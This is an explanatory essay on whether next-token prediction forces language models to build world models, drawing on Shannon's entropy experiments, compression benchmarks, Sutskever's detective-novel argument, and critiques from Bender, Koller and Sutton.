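# Does predicting text require understanding the world behind it? Next-token prediction as a route to general intelligence

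## Next-token prediction, hidden state and world models

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Developers first train nearly all such models to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from this task. Some think that good prediction forces a model to work out the events and minds behind the text, as a reader must to name the culprit on the last page of a detective story. Others think that the task concerns only words, and that a model can do it well without representing what the words are about. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, cites a 2022 survey in which language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained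 only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before training starts, a separate algorithm builds the vocabulary by collecting chunks of characters that occur often. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Tokens explain some odd failures, such as earlier models miscounting the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few chunks rather than ten letters. Such errors come from the input format, so they are poor evidence about what a model represents.

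Next-token prediction means giving a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities:

P(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Here w₁ is the first token, w_T the last, and the bar means "given". The equation holds for any distribution over texts. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that the probabilities of whole texts and the next-token probabilities determine each other. A model with the right next-token probabilities at every point would therefore have the right probabilities for whole chapters. Even though the model predicts only the next token, the probability it gives to a name on the last page of a book can depend on a remark in the first chapter, provided it can take in that much text at once.

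The training penalty, or loss, for one token is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured in bits. The loss is 1 bit if that probability was 1/2, 3 bits if it was 1/8, and zero if the model was certain of the token. Because probabilities multiply along a text, losses add. Three tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/2 have a joint probability of 1/32 and a total loss of 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 bits.

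On average, this penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose "yes" and "no" follow a certain passage equally often. A model that gives each a probability of 1/2 incurs a penalty of 1 bit every time. A model that gives "yes" 3/4 and "no" 1/4 incurs about 0.42 bits when "yes" comes and 2 bits when "no" comes, an average of about 1.21. Aboulalaâ notes that, up to rescaling, the logarithm is the only penalty that has this property and depends only on the probability of the token that came. The example also shows that even a perfect predictor incurs some penalty when the text so far leaves the next token open.

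### Base models and post-training

Training repeats a short cycle. The software takes a small random batch of text, computes the probability the model assigns to each token, adds up the loss, works out which direction each parameter should move to lower it, and moves all of them slightly that way. This process is not guaranteed to find the best possible parameters. Aboulalaâ describes the result as one configuration that the procedure happened to reach and that fits the data satisfactorily.

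A model that has had only this training is called a base model. It continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so it may respond to a question with another question. The chat assistants and coding agents that people use in 2026 have had further training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the full training sequence for a family of six models. The team first trained the largest, which has about 375 billion parameters, to predict the next token over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and other material. This stage used most of the computing power. In the second stage, called mid-training, the team trained the model on the same objective with about 1.9 trillion more tokens of selected data, including long documents and records of software agents at work.

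The last stage was post-training, which rewards chosen behaviour or correct answers. It often uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, a checker scores the outcome, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful behaviour more likely. The K2 Team post-trained separate models for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following, merged them into one, and finished with a round of training on demonstrations.

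The stages are not sharply separated. A model that has just finished mid-training is still a base model by the definition above, but it has already trained on a lot of instruction-following and agent data. The text also isn't all people describing the world, since the K2 Team's own pipelines generated about 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training data.

An influential view holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it a format and a style. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested part of this view on six base models and their post-trained versions. He compared the models' answers with the results of probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a given fact from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. For statements containing a negation, probes could tell true from false almost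 perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. Probes also did well at detecting whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but on this task post-training made the models' answers worse on average.

Both results limit what can be inferred from a model's answers. A base model may answer wrongly even when it has the information, and a finished product's right answer may depend on more than next-token prediction. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that bits-per-byte, the loss per byte of text, did not reliably predict how well coding models performed after post-training. The paper therefore compares base models by giving each the same further training.

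### Hidden state

Hidden state means the facts about the world that shape a text without being stated in it. Andreas, in *Language Models as World Models*, illustrates this with a story that goes back to Eugene Charniak's doctoral thesis. Janet and Penny are shopping for a present for Jack. Janet suggests a toy top, but Penny tells her not to get one because Jack already has one, then begins a new sentence with "He will". A sensible continuation depends on facts the story omits: Janet's top would be Jack's second, people seldom want two of the same toy, and a shop may take a present back. Hidden state also includes the mood of a customer writing a review and the board position produced by a written list of chess moves. A text usually leaves some of the hidden state uncertain, so a predictor can at best assign a probability to each possible state. This set of probabilities is called a belief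 state.

Aboulalaâ writes that no term in the training objective "refers to the world". This is correct, because the software computes the loss from tokens and probabilities alone, but it does not follow that the trained network represents only tokens. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander points out that evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, yet somebody doing a sum is thinking about numbers. Likewise, the training objective does not settle what a network represents. The analogy answers one argument against world models, but it is not evidence that a given network has one. If a network tracks hidden state, it does so because tracking lowered the loss, and a network can also lower the loss in other ways.

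Shortcuts are the most important of these. They are cues that predict well on the training data without tracking the hidden state. Mitchell describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Photographs of malignant lesions in its data more often included a ruler, so the network learned to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. Similarly, a language model that seemed able to judge whether one sentence implies another relied on surface features, such as how many words the two sentences shared. Its performance fell sharply when researchers tested it on sentences where those cues did not help. This kind of change between training and test data is called a distribution shift, and testing a model under one is the standard way to expose a shortcut.

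### Two senses of "world model"

A network that tracks hidden state is often said to have a world model, meaning an internal representation of the hidden state and how it changes, which the network uses to make predictions. Mitchell finds no agreed definition of the term, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) makes the same point before proposing a formal framework. Much of the disagreement about language models comes from using the term in two senses that set very different standards.

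In the weak sense, a network has a world model if the relevant facts can be read from its activations and the network uses them in predicting. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", give this a precise form. Let w be the state of the world, α the process that turns it into text, and f₁ the part of the network that turns text into activations. The activations contain a world model if there is a simple function g, for instance a linear one, such that

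g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

where φ(w) is a simplified description of the world. Reading the activations with g gives the same result as looking at the world and describing it.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, so Li and colleagues add conditions. No equally simple function should recover the description from the input, because then the network would not have needed to compute it. Nor should one recover it from the output, because then the description would follow directly from the task. They also ask for a causal test, in which changing the representation should change the prediction to match. Their example is a network that researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the sentiment of the review. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one.

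This standard concerns how a system makes its predictions, so accuracy alone does not meet it. Li and colleagues point out that a look-up table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly without containing anything worth calling a model of the game. They also acknowledge that the standard is modest, because it does not require the network to work out the results of actions.

In the strong sense, the representation must also support new tasks and changed conditions. Quanta Magazine uses this sense when it describes a world model as a kind of snow globe, a miniature of the environment on which an AI system can try out decisions before it acts. Andreas has proposed a scale between the weak and strong senses, which Mitchell illustrates with the solar system. A look-up table holds answers to a fixed list of questions. A map shows which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical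 model with moving planets, also gives their positions at later times. Only a simulator built on gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were five per cent heavier. A representation like the map can pass the weak test. Mitchell knew of little evidence that language models reach the level of the simulator.

A network does not automatically move up this scale by predicting well. *World Models* (2026), a survey, explains that "what if this had been different?" questions are harder because an internal state can contain everything needed to predict what comes next and still mix separate causes together, so that changing one disturbs the others.

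*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that can separate the two senses. Each square of a grid was assigned an arbitrary word, and language models were given a list of the words passed on a long walk between neighbouring squares. The models never received the grid itself, but their activations came to mirror its layout. They were then given a few examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and a new word to apply it to. On a four-by-four grid, accuracy reached only about 40%. Some models passed 75% when the prompt included every word's coordinates, so difficulty with the rule cannot explain the whole failure. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a context if it is readable there but plays no part in the response, and "flexibly deployable" if the network can use it in contexts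 other than the one that produced it.

The failure depends on the prompt, though. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy rose, even in base models, when worked examples from other grids, with the words placed differently, came before the same problem. Probes read the layout no better than before, but erasing it from the activations now harmed the answers more. The network already had the representation, and the examples increased how much it used it. A test of the strong sense can therefore give different results for the same network with different prompts, so a single failure is not conclusive.

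### Three claims

The thesis that next-token prediction leads to general intelligence combines three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. The best possible prediction of text requires tracking hidden state.
2. Training finds a solution that does so.
3. That solution is enough for general intelligence.

The first claim is about an ideal predictor and can be argued mathematically. The second is about real networks, which have limited data and size and whose training may stop well short of the ideal. According to *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, whether a network learns a world model depends on the training task, the network's architecture and how strongly learning favours simple functions. Claim 1 could be true and claim 2 false if shortcuts achieved most of the possible reduction in loss and training never got much further. Claim 2 could also be true and claim 1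 false. For example, a network might track the mood of reviewers because that is an efficient way to predict reviews, even though an enormous look-up table would predict them just as well.

Claim 3 could be false even if the other two are true. A network that tracked every piece on a chessboard would have a world model in the weak sense but no general intelligence. Evidence of a weak world model bears on claim 2, but claim 3 requires a strong one. Finding a board position in a network's activations therefore doesn't show that prediction leads to general intelligence. A model that fails on an altered task may still be tracking something.

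General intelligence here means the ability to learn and carry out a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a capable person, including under conditions and on tasks unlike those in training. Lepori and colleagues name adapting to unfamiliar conditions as one of the field's loftier goals, describing a system that can adjust its behaviour to "radically new contexts" after release. The definition concerns performance, not consciousness. Claim 3 has two versions under this definition. The strict version says that a base model could reach general intelligence through prediction alone. The looser version says that prediction supplies most of what is needed and that post-training makes it usable. The looser version can be tested directly on the systems of 2026.

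## The case that predicting text well requires understanding what produced it

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave the best-known version of this case on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In a conversation transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, asked him what made GPT-4 better than ChatGPT. Sutskever answered that the most important difference was a base model that predicted the next word more accurately. In his view, the better a network can predict a text, the more it understands the text.

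He admitted that this isn't intuitive and gave the example of a detective novel with a complicated plot, a large cast and unclear clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that he will name the criminal, "and that person's name is". The next word is the name. Someone who knew only the style of detective novels could tell that a name was coming, but giving a high probability to the right name seems to require working out who did it. A reader who has narrowed the field to eight equally likely suspects has a loss of 3 bits on that word, while one who has solved the case has almost none.

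Huang took the example to show that prediction requires reasoning. Sutskever was more cautious, saying that GPT-4's reasoning was not yet at the level of its other abilities and that it helped to ask a network to think out loud. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who taught Sutskever in Toronto, has also argued that a system has to understand what came before in order to predict the next word really well.

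### Text as a projection of the world

The detective story illustrates Sutskever's general claim that a network which captures the regularities in enough text ends up with a compressed representation of the process that produced it. He argued that more accurate prediction makes this representation more detailed. He called text "a projection of the world", a phrase that also appears in NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), the company's report of the talk. A projection such as a shadow loses most of an object's detail, but its outline depends on the object's shape. Similarly, people's motives, hopes and circumstances affect what they write. Sutskever also shared the view that post-training adds no new knowledge.

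Sutskever's best evidence that text carries such information was colour. Networks trained only on text rate red as more similar to orange than to blue, and blue as more similar to purple than to yellow. He thought visual facts leak into text slowly, but networks can learn them because they train on so much of it. A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime and so depends heavily on sight, while a network can train on trillions of words. He compared the relationship between text and images to an exchange rate, since a fact that takes one picture to learn may take a very large number of sentences.

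The colour example shows that text contains information about things its writers never set out to describe, but it is weaker evidence of understanding. A table of which colour words turn up in similar sentences would also place red near orange, and nobody would say the table understood colour.

Sutskever's confidence came from an older idea. He told Huang that one of the two ideas OpenAI started with was that a network could learn without labelled examples by compressing its data, which means rewriting the data in fewer bits without losing anything. He reasoned that a network has to extract the "hidden secrets" in data to compress it really well. The neuron that tracked the sentiment of Amazon reviews encouraged OpenAI's researchers in this belief. The link between prediction and compression is exact and decades older than neural language models.

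### Guessing English one letter at a time

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon set out to measure the entropy of English, which is the average number of bits per letter needed under the most efficient possible encoding. It is also the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach. Without any knowledge of English, it takes 4.70 bits to pick out one of 26 letters. Knowing how common each letter is lowers this to 4.14 bits, knowing the frequencies of pairs lowers it to 3.56, and knowing the frequencies of triples lowers it to about 3.3. Nobody had compiled frequency tables for longer sequences, so Shannon used a person as the predictor instead.

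Shannon's subject saw a passage up to a certain point and guessed the next symbol, which could be any letter or a space. She kept guessing until she was right, and Shannon recorded how many guesses she needed. In one passage of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times, and only eight symbols took more than five guesses.

These counts are enough to recover the whole passage. Shannon asked his readers to imagine an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the counts, the twin could recover the text by making the stated number of guesses at each point and keeping the last one. Because most of the counts are 1, they take up fewer bits than the letters did. Any good predictor can therefore be used to compress text. Modern programs use probabilities instead of guess counts. If a program gives a text probability P, it can compress the text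 to about log₂(1/P) bits, which is the program's total loss on that text.

In his main experiment, Shannon took 100 passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and varied how much of the preceding text the subject knew. He calculated the first two rows below from frequency tables and got the others from the experiment.

| Preceding letters known | First guess right | Bits per letter, lower and upper bound |
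|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.19 to 4.03 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.50 to 3.42 |
| 3 | 47% | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| about 100 | 80% | 0.6 to 1.3 |

The results are ranges because guess counts do not reveal probabilities. If qᵢ is the share of letters that the subject finds on guess number i, the entropy F lies between two sums:

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Suppose the first guess at a letter is right three quarters of the time and the second guess is right the rest of the time. If every letter has two candidates with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, the entropy is 0.81 bits per letter. If half of the letters are certain and the other half have two equally likely candidates, the entropy is 0.5 bits. Both texts produce the same counts of first and second guesses, and the two figures are the upper and lower bounds on the entropy for those counts. Shannon proved the lower bound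 only for an ideal predictor and used rough calculations to extend it to people.

Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) note in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* that Shannon's only subject was his wife. They repeated the experiment online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions about sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their estimate, extrapolated to unlimited context, was about 1.22 bits per character. They could not stop participants from looking the sentences up, but the rate of correct first guesses rose to nearly 80% at 100 characters of context, close to Shannon's figure.

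Neither experiment shows how people predict text. Shannon credited his subject with knowledge of the language's statistics, meaning familiarity with its words, idioms, clichés and grammar. He let her consult frequency tables and a dictionary, and did not claim that she needed to understand Thomas Jefferson.

### Compression as a test of intelligence

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, took that further step in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (1999). He argued that filling the gap in "Roses are ___" takes the same knowledge of the world as answering the question "What are roses?". He proposed compression as an objective replacement for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The best of the seven compression programs he tried needed 1.86 bits per character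 for *Alice in Wonderland* and 1.94 for a Thomas Hardy novel, far more than Shannon's upper bound of 1.3.

Mahoney also tested whether better compressors made more use of the structure of English. He scrambled the books by swapping letters within words, then pairs of words, then pairs of phrases. The swaps were reversible, so they removed no information, but they disrupted spelling, grammar and sense. Scrambling reduced compression more for the better compressors, which suggests that they had been exploiting this structure. The experiment is an early example of altering a text to find out what a predictor relies on.

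Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2009), turned the idea into an argument. Suppose a machine knows the probability P of every string that people might write, including whole conversations. When the judge asks a question q, the machine can work out the probability of each answer a:

P(a | q) = P(qa) / P(q)

Here qa is the question followed by the answer. If the machine draws its answers from this distribution, it gives each answer exactly as often as people do, so the judge can't tell it from a person. The reasoning is sound, but it requires the machine to have the right probabilities for every possible conversation, including those nobody has ever had. A low average loss on an existing collection of text guarantees much less, because questions that aren't in the collection don't affect the average.

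Mahoney also considered the objection that people learn some facts without words, such as that the sky is blue. He replied that a blind person can learn this by being told. Swimming or recognising a face requires non-verbal learning, but he doubted that anybody could devise a purely verbal test of such skills. He left open whether a program could learn a language from unlabelled text alone.

His benchmark and a related contest, the Hutter Prize, use the same gigabyte of Wikipedia. The prize is named after Marcus Hutter, who had proved that an ideal agent in an unknown environment should act as if the shortest program consistent with its observations controls that environment. His proof builds on the theory of Solomonoff induction. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* gives the record as about 110 megabytes, or roughly 0.9 bits per character. The file contains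 a lot of repetitive markup, so this figure isn't comparable with Shannon's figure for letters. Entrants must also count the size of the decompression program, so storing a copy of Wikipedia in it gives them no advantage.

This rule kept the contest fair but excluded large neural networks, the method that later worked. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in 2020 that neural networks would keep gaining abilities as developers made them larger. *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, an essay on his website, estimates that a model that is one terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits per byte would have to compress about 800 terabytes of text before the saving made up for the extra terabyte. The contest file is less than a hundred-thousandth of that size. According to the essay, the prize has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years.

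The essay treats prediction as a measure of intelligence but concedes that predicting a frozen encyclopedia mostly tests local regularities in the text. It proposes scoring systems on future edits to Wikipedia instead, because these depend on what happens in the world. Mahoney had a similar worry and kept his benchmark to one gigabyte partly because, with far more text, a program could estimate the probability of a sentence by counting how often it had appeared. Developers now train language models on many thousands of times as much text, so a low loss on familiar kinds of text may come partly from memory as well as from any grasp of what produced the text.

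### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, has argued that training a network to predict text written mostly by people need not limit it to their level of ability, because its task is to predict the writers, and predicting a writer can be harder than being one.

Cryptography provides the clearest example. A hash function turns any input into a short string of characters. Computing the string is fast, but for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from it. Suppose a simple program picks a random ten-digit number, computes its hash, and prints the hash followed by the number. Unless a predictor can invert the function, it can only guess the digits at random, which gives a loss of about 33 bits on the number. If it could check all ten billion candidates against the hash, that loss would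 fall almost to zero. The program that wrote the text didn't need to search, because it picked the number before computing the hash.

Ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. A scientist writing a paper reports what the instruments showed, whereas a predictor has to give the result a high probability before reading it. A student can make a slip in a calculation without any effort, but predicting the slip requires knowing both the correct method and the student's habits.

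*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, an article in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives a medical example that it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors treating patients with a new disease they do not understand write down that a bat farmer arrived with a cough and later developed a fever. The doctors only have to observe the patient to write this. Predicting the fever from the first half of the note, as a network must, is harder. A weak network might predict "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". The article argues that to become more and more accurate, a network at some point has to build a theory of the disease, which none of the writers had.

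These examples refute the idea that the writers' intelligence sets an upper limit on the task, but they do not show that a network will surpass the writers. In the hash example, no realistic network will invert a good hash function. It will incur the 33 bits of loss and reduce its loss somewhere easier. Because a network's size is limited, the difficulty of perfect prediction is a poor guide to which parts of the task it will learn. In the case notes example, if nine in ten earlier patients with the same cough developed a fever, a network can predict the next fever from that frequency alone. A theory of the disease helps only when a patient's combination of symptoms and history is new, and the example gives no reason to think that such patients are common enough in the notes for a network to learn the theory.

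### People and models at the same task

If prediction is harder than writing, people who write well might still predict badly. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, using OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Their 60 participants guessed the most likely next token at each point in random passages, seeing the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even a model with 125 million parameters, small even by 2022 standards, beat every participant.

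Practice made little difference. Seven people each guessed more than 500 tokens, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliarity with tokens explains part of the gap, which shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. They also cite a similar result for a podcast transcript, where the pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time and GPT-2's guesses 36%.

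Models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens, not to name the most likely one. Nobody can write out probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so in a second experiment 54 people saw two candidates, the true next token and one generated by a small GPT-2 model, and said how likely each was. Shlegeris and colleagues used these answers to estimate a human loss, which was higher than the small model's. The estimate is rough because participants could choose from only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and people are poor at stating calibrated probabilities.

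*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict text better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that a model that scores well on web text may still plan poorly. All the models in these comparisons are several years old. Newer models predict better, so their lead over people has probably widened.

The result supports Yudkowsky's claim that predicting web text is harder than writing it. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and attend to features that don't affect whether a text makes sense. But GPT-2 predicted better than people in the second experiment and wrote less coherently than they do, so when two different kinds of predictor are compared, the better one does not always understand more. Mahoney's proposed test has the same problem.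 Ren and colleagues report that by 2019 the best computational model had reached 1.08 bits per character on English, lower than their own estimate for people. The texts differed, so the comparison is loose, but no machine of that period came close to human intelligence.

Sutskever's claim might still hold within one family of models, where a larger network trains on similar data and reaches a lower loss. He had this comparison in mind when he discussed GPT-4.

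### Predicting someone wiser than the writers

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutskever that next-token prediction could match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Even if no such person exists, the network has learned from ordinary people's text how thoughts, feelings and ideas lead to behaviour, so it should be able to work out how someone with an unusual combination of traits would behave. He said this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

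The hash and case-notes examples concern tokens that appear in the training text, so the loss rewards a network for predicting them correctly. Sutskever's wiser person appears nowhere in the data, and nothing in training checks the network's answers about such a person. Those answers fall outside the network's training conditions, so they require a world model in the strong sense. Plenty of text does describe wise people, but ordinary writers wrote it, so a network that predicts it accurately may produce what those writers imagine wisdom sounds like. Extrapolation might work where traits combine in regular ways, as when a network has learned from games between players of many strengths, but Sutskever gave Patel no example of it working.

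### The training task and what it builds

Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a more modest argument, that people who dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors confuse the process that shaped a system with what goes on inside it. Alexander draws a comparison with human evolution, then extends it to how the brain learns. According to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting its connections when it is wrong. Someone facing a tiger, for example, predicts best by knowing that tigers pounce. If the theory is right, prediction shaped human thought too.

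He supports this with research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A rule based on the last token would do badly, because the break depends on how long the line already is. The researchers found that the network tracks its position in the line and the expected line length. It represents these quantities as points along twisted curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. The objective rewarded only a good probability for the next token, yet training produced a mechanism that measures length.

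Line length is a property of the page, so tracking it requires far less understanding of the world than working out which of a detective's suspects is guilty. The example still shows that "it only predicts the next token" is a poor guide to what a network computes. The comparison with the brain is also limited because predictive coding, even if correct, describes a brain that learns from several senses and from its own actions.

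### Which steps are argued and which are assumed

The case starts from a solid premise that text depends on hidden state, so taking that state into account improves some predictions. The colour example supports this. Shannon also proved a related result for ideal predictors, that knowing more of the preceding text never reduces the chance of finding the next letter within a given number of guesses.

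It is harder to show that predicting text requires understanding. A network never receives the culprit's identity as a separate input. It works out whatever it can about the crime from the words on earlier pages, so there must be some rule that leads directly from those words to the right probabilities. Sutskever's case holds only if every feasible rule of this kind involves something that deserves to be called understanding. There are too many possible novels for a look-up table to be practical, which supports his case. But a table is not the only alternative, and when he told Huang that good compression must extract the secrets in the data, he offered this as an intuition.

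He also treated loss as a single measure of understanding. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens concern spelling, grammar and stock phrases, which a network can get better at predicting without getting better at solving crimes. His evidence was that GPT-4 predicted text better than its predecessor and also did better at difficult tasks, but this is a correlation across a few models from one company, and those models had also been through post-training.

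Finally, the case assumes that training will produce the understanding that excellent prediction requires. Sutskever's detective story describes what an excellent predictor would have to do on the last page, but he did not report that GPT-4 had read a new detective novel and named the culprit. He told Patel that the approach would go very far but that general intelligence would probably take a somewhat different form, and he developed this reservation further in 2025.

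## The case that predicting text is a narrow task about words

Critics of Sutskever's argument often say that a language model "just" predicts the next word. The phrase covers four independent objections: that words alone cannot teach meaning, that text records what people say rather than what happens, that models learn shortcuts in training, and that tokens are the wrong thing to predict.

### Words without meaning

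The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it has. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning, in their definition, links form to something outside language. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of things speakers want to get across, then meaning is a relation

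M ⊆ E × I

which contains a pair (e, i) whenever speakers can use expression e to convey intent i. Understanding e means recovering i. A language model's training data contains a great many expressions and no intents.

Their best-known argument is a story about two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

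The octopus handles small talk well, because its replies only have to sound like B. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for comments. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but those words appear in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", and B used to praise A's messages about mangos and nails. So it replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this because she assumes the writer meant something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus fails here because a useful answer depends on what bears and sticks are like. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

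The octopus has much less to learn from than a language model. It hears only two people, who may never have mentioned a bear before, while a model trains on the writing of millions of people, many of whom describe bears, sticks and fights. Bender and Koller reply that quantity makes no difference in principle, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That is true only if the octopus can do nothing but memorise. A predictor that had learned how heavy, fast or sharp things are could combine those facts to answer a message it had never seen.

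A second example in the same paper shows where such facts could come from. Bender and Koller imagine a model that is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and must then predict a given program's output. They consider this impossible because the code does not come with its results. But they acknowledge that GitHub also holds unit tests, short pieces of code that state what a program should return for a given input. They count these as partial grounding, which a learner could use only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. A next-token predictor does not need to be equipped in this way, because the expected result is one more token in the file and working it out lowers the loss. Ordinary prose also pairs problems or instructions with their results, as in worked sums, recipes followed by readers' complaints, and assembly instructions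 followed by reviews.

Bender and Koller also argue that a model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs could not answer questions about a picture, because nothing connects the two. Later work makes this less certain. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) examines the hypothesis that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in similar ways, and offers an explanation of why language models align with vision models mostly as they get larger. If two networks arrange the same things in similar patterns, somebody could in principle match words to pictures by comparing the patterns, without any labels. A partial match falls well short of that, but it is more than one would expect from the octopus story.

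Part of the objection still holds. The octopus could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects, and neither could a network that had only ever received text. If understanding a word requires linking it to the object it names, text alone is not enough. But a predictor can track hidden state without that link. It might encode the fact that a longer arm makes a catapult throw further, even if it could not recognise a catapult.

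The slogan for this objection, "stochastic parrots", comes from Bender's next paper on the subject, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, written with Timnit Gebru and others in 2021. The paper described a language model as a system that strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to what they mean. "Stochastic" means random and refers to the way the model draws its words from a probability distribution. Weights & Biases' interview with Bender, *Emily M. Bender*, covers both papers.

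Calling a language model "just a next-token predictor" assumes that predicting words involves no sensitivity to meaning, which is the point in dispute. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Downes, Forber and Grzankowski observe that a next-word predictor is a stochastic parrot only if that assumption is true. They also argue that a description need not stop at tokens. At the lowest level, a language model only multiplies and adds numbers. People call it a next-token predictor because of what its training rewarded, and in their view similar reasons justify going a little further and describing what the model has learned, such as which earlier word a pronoun refers to. This is a good reply to the word "just", but it leaves open how much meaning a given network has learned.

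### What people say and what happens

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, agrees that text comes from people who understand the world, but argues that a system can mimic them without sharing their understanding. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that a world model would predict what will happen, whereas language models predict what a person would say.

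Sutton also objected that nothing shows whether a chatbot has said the right thing, whereas a system that predicts an event can be checked against what happens. He considers having a goal the essence of intelligence, and said a language model has none. Patel suggested that its goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replied that this doesn't count, because the model's predictions don't influence the tokens.

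Patel also objected that next-token prediction is what Sutton was asking for, a guess about what comes next followed by an update on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world does in response. The two men were describing different stages of a model's development. During pretraining, the next token comes from text someone else wrote. If that text is a transcript, the network has to predict both speakers, and the training software adjusts its parameters when the network predicts a reply poorly. Sutton's description fits a released chatbot, which writes its own tokens and whose parameters normally stay fixed whatever happens next. Part of his complaint also applies to pretraining. The network's output never affects the text that follows, so the network can learn only from what followed other people's actions.

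His distinction between saying and happening is less sharp than it sounds, because what people write often depends on what happened. Suppose a diarist writes "rain" on 90% of wet days and, through carelessness, on 5% of dry ones. If 30% of days are wet, the probability that the next entry contains "rain" is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.305

Predicting what the diarist writes therefore involves predicting the weather. Without further information, the loss when the next word is "rain" is about 1.7 bits. If the entry has already mentioned wet boots and an abandoned picnic, and a predictor infers that it certainly rained, the probability it assigns to "rain" rises to 0.9 and the loss falls to about 0.15 bits.

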